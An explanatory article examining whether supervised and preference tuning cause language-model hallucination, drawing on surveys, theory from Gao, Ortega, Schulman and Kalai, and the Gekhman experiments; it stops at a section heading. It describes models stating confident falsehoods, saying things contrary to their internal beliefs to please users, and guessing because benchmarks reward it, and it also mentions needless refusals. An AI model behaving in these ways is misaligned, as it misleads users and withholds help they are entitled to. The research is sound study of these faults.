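# Does tuning language models to human preferences cause hallucination?

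## What the claim says

A hallucination is a plausible statement in a language model's output that is false, or that has no support in what the model has learned or in the preceding text. Developers first train a model to predict text, then tune it to answer in the way people want. According to one explanation, tuning is partly to blame for hallucination because the example answers contain facts the model never learned, which teaches it to state facts it has not learned. It is also common to assume the opposite, that better-aligned models hallucinate less. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a paper on models that claim abilities they lack, describes this as the standard framing.

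*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a language model's answer to a request for a biography of George James Rankin, a politician little known today. The answer describes him as a dedicated educator with a passion for fostering learning. The survey prints no answer from an untuned model, so the following comparison is invented. A base model, trained only to predict text, is given a few short biographies and then Rankin's name. In a hundred attempts, it might continue with "politician" thirty times, "judge" twenty-five times, "educator" twenty times, and something else the rest of the time. A tuned model might write the educator sentence ninety times out of a hundred, in the tone of an encyclopedia.

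Both models are often wrong about Rankin. The dispute is over whether the tuning introduced a falsehood, turned a hesitant guess into a flat assertion, or left in place an error that it could have removed. Huang and colleagues themselves classify the case as a fault of the training data, which included Wikipedia text about Rankin, but too little for the model to recall him well.

### How a model comes to answer questions

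In pretraining, a network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and training reduces $-\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, which is large when the actual next token had a low probability. The network learns facts as a by-product, because they help it predict the text. It also learns popular errors. If the text often credits Edison alone with the light bulb, the network learns to do the same. The resulting base model completes documents, so when given only a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Researchers who want answers usually put a few solved examples before the question.

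According to the claim, the harm occurs during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues this training on a much smaller collection of instructions, each paired with an answer to imitate. People or other models write the answers, generally without checking which facts the network already knows. If the collection contains a correct biography of Rankin, training pushes the network towards "politician" whether or not pretraining gave it any way to know that.

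In preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those choices, typically so that the probability of raters preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method has a term for truth, so training favors true answers to the extent that raters notice and reward truth.

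Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the human rater with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, and the program rewards it if the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. This stage uses no human preferences, so a rise in hallucination that appears only after it would be poor evidence that preference tuning is to blame. The distinction matters because developers now mix many kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how post-training, the general name for everything after pretraining, now serves many more goals than aligning models with human wishes, which first motivated RLHF.

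### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

The 2023 survey divides hallucinations into two groups. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or can't be verified against them. The survey's examples are the claims that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon and that unicorns roamed Atlantis around 10,000 BC. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from a text the user supplied, or from the model's own earlier steps. For example, a model might summarise a paragraph that places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region, but say the source is in some mountain ranges. The claim about tuning mostly concerns factuality hallucinations, because it is about what the model has learned.

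A statement can be true even if the reference text does not support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of an answer that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but the reference text does not contain it.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relays a stricter, formal definition from computability theory, under which a model hallucinates if, after any finite number of training examples, its output for some input still differs from the single correct output. Taken literally, this makes "I don't know" a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. That is awkward here because much of the argument about tuning is about whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

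Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

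$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, and zero is a perfect score.

Suppose a base model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.8 and gets four right, and gives the other five with confidence 0.3 and gets one right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. Now suppose that after tuning, the model gives the same ten answers, each with confidence 0.95. All ten fall into one group, half of them are right, and the ECE is 0.45. Accuracy is unchanged, but the practical loss is large. A user who discards every answer with confidence below 0.5 would remove four of the base model's five errors, along with one correct answer, but none of the tuned model's errors.

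A model that attached 0.5 to all ten answers would have a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence would give no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on how confidence is measured. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the surveyors) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it measures confidence in a particular wording, so a model that knows a fact and could phrase it five ways may score low. A model can also express confidence in words, which may not match its token probabilities. Below, a "confident error" is a wrong answer with high confidence in either sense.

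### Where the wording comes from

Much of the current vocabulary appears in the first version of the 2023 survey, in a passage on hallucination from alignment. Huang and colleagues name two faults there. "Capability misalignment" arises when the answers used in SFT require more than the model learned in pretraining, which trains it to produce content beyond its knowledge boundary, the limit of what it can answer from pretraining. "Belief misalignment" is a divergence between what the model's internal activations indicate is true and what it writes, for instance to please the person asking. In both terms, "misalignment" means a mismatch, not the hostile aims it often refers to in writing on AI safety, so "capability mismatch" is a clearer name for the first fault.

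For belief misalignment, the survey cites several experimental papers on internal signs of truth and on models that agree with users against the facts. For the capability mismatch, it cites only a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The survey's wording is also milder than the claim people now repeat. It says that such training amplifies the *risk* of hallucination. A later version of the survey sorts the two mechanisms by training stage, attributing the demand for unknown facts to SFT and the pull towards pleasing answers to RLHF. This is clearer, since the two mechanisms call for different tests.

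Other surveys repeat these two faults, often without adding evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)*, call them "knowledge inequality" and "sycophancy", and write that training on answers beyond the model's knowledge "undoubtedly" makes hallucination more likely. Alansari and Luqman cite the 2023 survey for capability misalignment, but they shift the claim from unknown facts in SFT partly to tone in RLHF. They write that alignment training encourages definitive answers where knowledge is missing, and that RLHF may favour coherence and confidence over factual accuracy. Cossio repeats both terms and supports them with a paper on hallucination standards for specialised models and another on how RLHF affects generalisation and diversity. Judging by their titles, neither paper was meant to test whether tuning makes models invent facts.

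The claim still appears in work published in 2026. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists mismatched training among the causes of hallucination, along with data and the way models generate text. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes hallucination as partly a side effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, and attributes the effect to what people like to hear. So a reader can find the same claim in half a dozen places with very little independent support behind it.

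Most of the direct experimental work is newer than the original survey. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on a method for reducing hallucination during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), summarises a line of studies according to which SFT can introduce or amplify hallucinations when it trains a model to give answers that go beyond what the model has reliably learned. Introducing hallucinations and amplifying existing ones are different effects, and the evidence for each looks different.

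### Three things the claim could mean

"Tuning causes hallucination" has at least these readings:

- Tuning creates new false statements. The plainest sign would be questions that the base model answers correctly and the tuned model gets wrong. Better evidence would come from two copies of one base model, tuned on different examples, if the copy that saw more unfamiliar facts then made more mistakes on questions outside both sets. Such comparisons have to allow for length. A tuned model that writes three paragraphs where the base model wrote a line will make more false statements even at the same rate of error per statement.
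- Tuning makes existing errors sound certain. The tuned model would then be wrong on roughly the same questions as before, with higher probabilities on its wrong answers or fewer words of doubt, as in the ten-answer example. The main finding of *The Alignment Paradox* is of this sort: Huang and colleagues count errors made with a confidence of at least 0.95 and find many more of them in tuned models. Accuracy fell in the same models, so certainty may not be the whole of it.
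- Tuning fails to remove errors that were already there. Base and tuned models would make the same mistakes with similar confidence, and a changed tuning procedure, one that taught abstention, would reduce them. The origin of the error then lies in pretraining. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes such an origin when it notes that, for a model without the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking.

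The three are compatible, since a single round of tuning could have each effect on different questions, but their remedies differ. If SFT creates falsehoods, the remedy is to choose examples that fit what the model learned in pretraining. If tuning inflates certainty, the remedy is to limit how far training can push probabilities up. If the errors are left over from pretraining, the remedy is to include examples of answering "I don't know". "Cause" also has a weaker meaning in this last case, because tuning only failed to fix errors that already existed.

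### Knowing and answering

All of these readings involve a capability-behaviour gap, the difference between what a model can be shown to know or do and what it says or does when asked. There are four possible combinations of knowledge and behaviour.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows** | A correct answer, unless it gives something other than what it knows | A needless refusal |
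| **The model does not know** | A hallucination, or a lucky guess | A warranted abstention |

Most factual hallucination falls at the bottom left. According to the capability mismatch argument, which concerns the bottom row, a model trained only on examples of answering will answer where it should abstain. This is a gap in the strict sense only if the model has some internal sign that it does not know and answers anyway, because its behaviour then falls short of its capability. Without such a sign, the model is simply ignorant, and an honest report of its own state would not have helped.

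Belief misalignment is the exception in the top left, because the model holds the right answer but gives a different one. Crude remedies for hallucination produce the top-right case. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often will cut hallucinations even if it refuses at random, so a fall in false answers means little unless we also count the correct answers lost.

The table extends to abilities as well as facts. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* concerns models that falsely claim they can protect a user. It proposes a version of the mismatch argument, in which training teaches models to try to help in every situation but covers what to do when they cannot act for only a few well-known kinds of risk. In those cases, a model might learn to refer the user elsewhere. If that is right, training models to be more helpful without teaching these limits more widely should lead them to claim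 more abilities they lack.

Sorting real questions into the two rows requires a test of what the model knows, and the result depends on the test. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes asking the same simple question through several different prompts and treating the model as lacking the answer if it doesn't get it right reliably. The base model imagined at the start, which wrote "politician" thirty times in a hundred, would fail that test. Under a looser standard that only requires the right answer to be the most frequent one, the same model would count as knowing what Rankin did for a living.

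## What theory predicts

Three arguments link training to hallucination. The first is about copying answers from people who know more than the model, the second is about tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and the third is about raters who like an assured tone. One example can illustrate all three. A model is asked 1,000 questions, each about a different person's birthday. It learned 600 of the dates in pretraining and has no information about the other 400.

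### Copying better-informed writers

Suppose a developer tunes this model on birthday questions answered by writers who looked up every date and so never had to abstain. SFT trains the model to give high probability to whatever the writers would write. For the 600 familiar people, it can do this by giving the right date. For the other 400, it can predict that the writers would give a date, but not which one, so it does best by spreading its probability evenly over 365 days. If it then answers by sampling from those probabilities, it will give about one right date (400/365 ≈ 1.1) and assert about 399 false ones.

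Saying "I don't know" would make the model a worse imitator of the writers it was trained on, because they never wrote that. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all dates, its training loss on an unfamiliar birthday is ln 365, about 5.9. Giving half of that probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss by ln 2, about 0.7. This example assumes that the writers know every answer, that the model can't look anything up, and that training has taught it the writers' habits but not the dates it is asked for.

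Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, gave the argument in general form. Behaviour cloning means training a model to maximise the probability of what human experts did, and SFT is one case of it. Let $x$ be what both the expert and the model can see, $u$ something only the expert knows, and $a$ the expert's action. The best imitation is then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_u P(a \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x).$$

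Drawing an action from this sum is the same as drawing a value of $u$ from the model's guesses and then acting as an expert would after observing that value. In the birthday case, $u$ is the date, so the model picks a date at random from its guesses and states it as if it had just looked it up.

Gao's main worry is that this failure is hard to notice. A developer might try to put everything the expert knew into the prompt, but if one item is missing, the model will fill it in with a guess, and nothing in the output will show this. The model will also ask for information only as often as the expert did, which is too seldom for a model that knows less. Differences in ability can cause the same problem. If the model is worse than the expert at mental arithmetic and both have a calculator, the model will copy the expert's habit of rarely using it.

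In the converse case, the model knows more than the writers. Suppose the writers know only 300 of the birthdays, all among the 600 that the model knows, and write "I don't know" for the other 700. If the model can tell which people the writers would have heard of, it imitates them best by answering "I don't know" 700 times, including for 300 people whose birthdays it knows. It makes no false statements, but it loses half of its correct answers. Gao regards this as less dangerous, though it could lead developers to underestimate the model. Both faults can occur in one model if the writers know more than it does about some subjects and less about others.

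This argument also applies to models that haven't been tuned. Gao counts prompting GPT-3, a base model, as behaviour cloning, since pretraining makes a network imitate everyone who wrote its text. Such a model should invent birthdays for the same reason. SFT changes whom the model imitates. On the web, some questions go unanswered and some people reply that they don't know, while the writers of SFT examples usually answer. So the argument supports the claim that tuning creates new false statements only to the extent that the tuning examples contain fewer abstentions than similar passages in the pretraining text. Gao reports no experiment and instead points to the many papers on hallucination in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those hallucinations could have other causes.

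### When a guess becomes evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a closely related problem mathematically, using a game with two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's play. As long as the model only predicts what the expert will find, it is right to treat the expert's choice as evidence, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

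When the model has to choose, it imitates the expert by opening each box with probability 1/2. Every opened box in its data contained the prize, so it then predicts with certainty that the box it opened contains the prize. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box the model opens. Ordinary conditioning gives $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$. The correct calculation treats the choice as an outside intervention, written $do(a)$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged: $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$.

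In a language model, the actions are the words it has already written. A model that has guessed "educator" for George James Rankin would continue as if someone who knew Rankin had written the word, and might then credit him with a passion for fostering learning. In long answers, one guess should therefore lead to others that agree with it, which Gao's argument alone does not predict.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated an imitator on five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. The expert picked the best machine 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as the expert's settled on a wrong machine in two of the three published runs. An imitator that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. These runs, of twenty pulls each, illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it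 matters in a language model.

They say the effect is negligible when the visible text reveals what the expert knew, for instance because the user has pasted in the relevant document. Their remedy is to have an expert supply the right action at each point in the model's own attempts. An SFT dataset can't provide this, because it contains recorded answers, which stop being relevant as soon as the model does something the expert did not.

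### Schulman, Goldberg and the case for reinforcement learning

John Schulman applied the imitation argument to chatbots in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he described a network as holding a kind of knowledge graph of facts from its training data, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that operates on this graph. If the tuning examples include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, and the graph contains "sci-fi", the network learns to output facts from the graph. If they include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the graph doesn't contain the title *Solo*, the network learns to answer even when the graph lacks the fact, although the example answer is correct. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what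 is in the graph.

Schulman drew a testable prediction from this. Some developers were training small models on ChatGPT's answers, following the recipe behind a model called Alpaca. Because ChatGPT stores more facts than the small models do, he expected them to pick up its helpful manner but also to hallucinate more.

Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument at greater length and distinguished two things that could happen when the model doesn't know the answer to a training question. It may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise, as developers want, but in this case that means learning to make things up. Goldberg says the argument "provably holds" but gives no proof. The conclusion depends on what the network learns from the example, which logic alone can't determine. From an unfamiliar answer about Han Solo, it could learn to invent film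 titles, learn to answer every question, or learn only the title of one film.

Goldberg and Schulman both offered the argument as a reason for reinforcement learning, which complicates its later use against preference tuning. Goldberg expects invented answers to score badly in the long run because they are usually wrong, which would teach the model to rely on what it knows or abstain. Schulman similarly argued that examples in SFT can teach a model the phrases for expressing doubt or admitting an error, but that it takes reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them. Citing Schulman for the view that RLHF causes hallucination therefore gets his argument backwards, since he blames SFT and treats RLHF as part of the solution.

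Whether reinforcement learning reduces hallucination depends on how answers are scored. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, and warns that this is hard to get right. If a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward, so it may first need some supervised fine-tuning on abstention. Schulman had doubts about the scores OpenAI was using. He said its reward model gave no good measure of how much better or more correct one answer was than another, and that the raters whose judgments it was trained on often lacked the information to check a claim and approved "what's convincing, what sounds right".

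### Errors that come before tuning

According to a rival account, the errors exist before tuning. In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

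Their proof turns the writing of text into a yes-or-no question. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. A language model $\hat p$ gives every text a probability, so one can use it as a classifier: call a text valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise call it an error. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid texts at their natural frequency and half of it errors picked uniformly at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes, then

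$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The term $\delta$ measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the distribution that the training text came from.

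The bound comes from two kinds of classification mistake. The first is an error above the threshold. The model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, but it makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The second is a valid text below the threshold, which the model has underrated. If $\delta$ is small, the model still gives about the right total probability to texts below the threshold. The valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, so the rest must go to errors.

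A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the model puts all of its probability on a reply that is rare in real text, which makes $\delta$ large. But Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the training loss when one scales the probabilities of all above-threshold texts up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a network flexible enough to make that adjustment will end up with a small $\delta$ after pretraining, and will therefore make errors.

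Which facts will a base model get wrong? OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the animals' birthdays. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in ways a network can learn, but no amount of skill will reveal a birthday from a picture. For facts of this kind, which follow no pattern, there is a more specific bound. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of candidates, and one way to write it. It also allows the training data to contain "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question occurs with an answer exactly once. With probability of at least 99%,

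$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

The singleton rate matters because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next ones will belong to people who have not appeared at all, and the model can only guess at those. People often quote the result as "at least 20% hallucinations if 20% of the facts appear once". With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the formula gives about 19%, minus $\delta$. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. For large $N$ the bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is hardly above the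 singleton rate.

The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since text repeats these constantly. It doesn't explain why models invent books and articles, which is among the best-known kinds of hallucination, because other texts mention most publications several times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network stores titles less well than a database would. Their general theorem covers errors from poor models, but repetition in the training data is then only part of the explanation. The analysis also assumes that training text contains no falsehoods and that users ask questions like those in it. Neither is true in practice, and dropping either assumption should increase the errors.

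None of this makes hallucination inevitable after tuning. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, did sums and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) also says that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. But by the theorem, a model that stops making such errors must have a large $\delta$. So a tuned model that has lost this kind of calibration may be worse or better than before, depending on whether its probability moved to false answers or to abstentions. ECE is a different measure, and a model that abstains well can still have a low ECE on the questions it does answer.

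### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist after tuning because of the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average and an abstention scores none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. On the thousand birthdays, a model that guesses at the 400 unknown dates scores about 601, compared with 600 for one that abstains, but makes about 399 false statements.

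A penalty for errors reverses the ranking. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

and multiplying by $1-t$ reduces this to $p > t$. So the rule tells the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3 (the preprint prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects), and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, the birthday guesser falls from 601 points to about 202. With a penalty of 9, it falls to about −2,989, while the model that abstains has 600 throughout. Giving an abstention $t$ points and an error zero creates the same incentive.

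Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

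It is less certain that benchmarks change how models behave than that their scoring rewards guessing. Benchmarks don't train models, and OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, and so end up with models that guess. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers affects models more directly. If the checking program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else, the training itself rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but they also suggest that current post-training may make some hallucinations worse.

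One objection is that the point about incentives is old. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, and a 2021 paper by Xin and colleagues on selective prediction, in which models may decline to answer. School exams have deducted marks for wrong answers for decades. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the idea "is not new".

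The preprint replies that earlier work usually applied the penalty without stating it in the question, and only in specialist tests of hallucination. When the penalty is hidden, no model that makes mistakes can score best at every penalty level, because a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and worse when it is low. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust to each level. A few specialist tests also can't outweigh many ordinary ones that reward guessing. The preprint contrasts this with a model that begins too many replies with "Certainly". A single test could cure that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers them on nearly every other test.

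This is a fair defence of the remedy's novelty, but not of the diagnosis. The age of the idea matters less to what causes hallucination than whether such incentives have shaped the models people use. The survey of tests shows that the incentive exists, and a comparison of two OpenAI models in the *Nature* paper is consistent with it, but neither isolates the incentive's effect on training. The *Nature* version also notes a drawback of stating the penalty, which is that users seldom say how confident they want an answer to be.

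### Raters who prefer assurance

The remaining argument concerns preference tuning proper. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to some question, $\pi(y)$ the probability after tuning and $r(y)$ the reward. Tuning tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

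where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta\ln Z$. If we put this into the objective, the $\pi_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

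Now consider two answers, one assured and one hedged, and suppose that raters choose the assured one 70% of the time whether or not it is true. Under the usual reward model, $\sigma(r_{\text{assured}} - r_{\text{hedged}}) = 0.7$, so the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), about 0.85. Dividing one value of $\pi^*$ by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{assured})}{\pi^*(\text{hedged})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{assured})}{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}\; e^{0.85/\beta}.$$

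If the starting model hedged 90% of the time, its odds of giving the assured answer were 1 to 9. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,784, which raises the odds to about 532 to 1. The tuned model therefore gives the assured answer about 99.8% of the time.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Assured answers after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

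Tuning can thus turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. The result depends on the strength of that preference as well as on $\beta$. If raters preferred the confident answer only 55% of the time, the same calculation at $\beta = 0.1$ would give 45% confident answers.

Whether this preference among raters leads tuning to create falsehoods or only to make them sound certain depends on what the hedged answer was. If it was "possibly 10 September, but I'm not sure" and the assured one is "10 September", the model is wrong as often as before, but the answer no longer includes a warning. If the hedged answer was "I don't know", the number of false dates on the 400 unknown birthdays rises from about 40 to about 398. In this simple version, the reward is the same for every date, so the model's probabilities would still be spread evenly over the calendar,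 and asking it the same question several times would expose the guess. Explaining wrong answers with a high token probability requires a further assumption, such as a reward that favours particular wordings or particular wrong answers.

The most important assumption is that raters ignore truth. Suppose instead that they choose an assured answer over a hedge 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Relative to hedging, the rewards are then ln 4, about 1.39, and ln(2/3), about −0.41. If a model is right with probability $p$, assured answers earn more than hedges on average when $1.39p - 0.41(1-p) > 0$, or when $p$ is above roughly 0.23. This is the scoring rule again, but the raters' habits set the threshold. For an unknown birthday $p$ is 1/365, and at $\beta = 0.1$ tuning would cut assured answers from 10% to about 0.2%. The same mechanism can therefore nearly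 eliminate hallucination or make it nearly universal, depending on whether raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hedge.

The derivation also describes an optimum that real training may not reach, because developers stop early and reward models predict raters' preferences imperfectly. DPO has the same optimum in theory, but when each pair has only one recorded winner, its loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows. An answer with almost no starting probability will stay rare even if raters like it, which helps quantify Goldberg's worry about models that never abstain. If the starting model writes "I don't know" once in a million answers, a 70% preference for that reply at $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to only about 0.5%. Gao also noticed that the penalty is the same for a change that corrects the model's confidence as for any other change of the same size, so adjusting $\beta$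 can't single out the useful changes.

### Where the predictions differ

All of these arguments imply that hallucinations should be concentrated beyond the knowledge boundary, and that a model will learn to abstain there only if its examples, scores or raters favour abstention. They are also all compatible with the model having an internal sign of its ignorance, as it does in the birthday example, where its probability is spread over 365 dates. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

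| Change | Imitation | Scoring | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning at all | Errors where the writers of the pretraining text knew more | Errors at roughly the singleton rate or above | No prediction |
| SFT on answers from a better-informed model | More false answers | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Raters learn to favour warranted doubt | No direct effect | Little lasting effect if developers still select for accuracy | More hedging and abstention |
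| Reinforcement learning that gives 0 both for errors and for "I don't know" | Depends on the SFT before it | More guessing | No effect from raters' tastes |

The last row shows a disagreement about whether reinforcement learning reduces overconfidence. Gao and Goldberg expected it to, because an overconfident model would earn less reward. That holds if errors score lower than abstentions. If both score zero, overconfidence doesn't reduce the reward, and Kalai and colleagues are right that the best policy is to guess every time.

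Even supporters of the imitation argument would disagree about SFT restricted to facts that the model already knows. On Schulman's account it should be safe, since every example teaches the network to report what is in its graph. But Gao's ideal imitator, trained on writers who always give a date, would still give dates for the 400 people it knows nothing about. Under both accounts, the same behaviour best copies the writers on the training questions. They differ on whether a real network learns from those examples to state what it knows or to give an answer whether or not it knows.

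## Experiments that vary how much of the training material a model already knows

Researchers can test the imitation argument by tuning copies of one base model on sets of correct answers that differ in how many facts are new to the model. Three groups published versions of this test in 2024, using PaLM 2 and Llama 2, base models from 2023. All three found an effect in the predicted direction. Later work found the effect in newer models too, but also gives reason to doubt that a learned habit of invention explains the whole effect.

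### Measuring what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions generated from the database Wikidata. To find out whether the model knew an answer, they put the question to it after ten different prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same kind. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers drawn at random from its probabilities. These 170 attempts put each question in one of four categories:

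| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

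A question counts as Unknown only if all 170 of the model's answers to it are wrong. The category seems reliable, since none of the models tuned on a single category, or on the natural mixture, got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each. Every set had the same mix of 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels, and every answer was correct. The sets differed only in their share of Unknown questions, which ranged from none to all. Training lasted for 50 passes (epochs) through the set, by which time the model could reproduce every answer. The test questions were about people and places that did not appear in the training sets, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

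The experiment uses accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. In general this is risky, because a model that starts saying "I don't know" also loses accuracy. It matters less here. Gekhman and colleagues counted abstentions in the half-Unknown set and found that the tuned model answered every test question, so all its errors were wrong answers rather than abstentions. The scoring accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, but in a sample of 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong.

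### Unknown facts and long training

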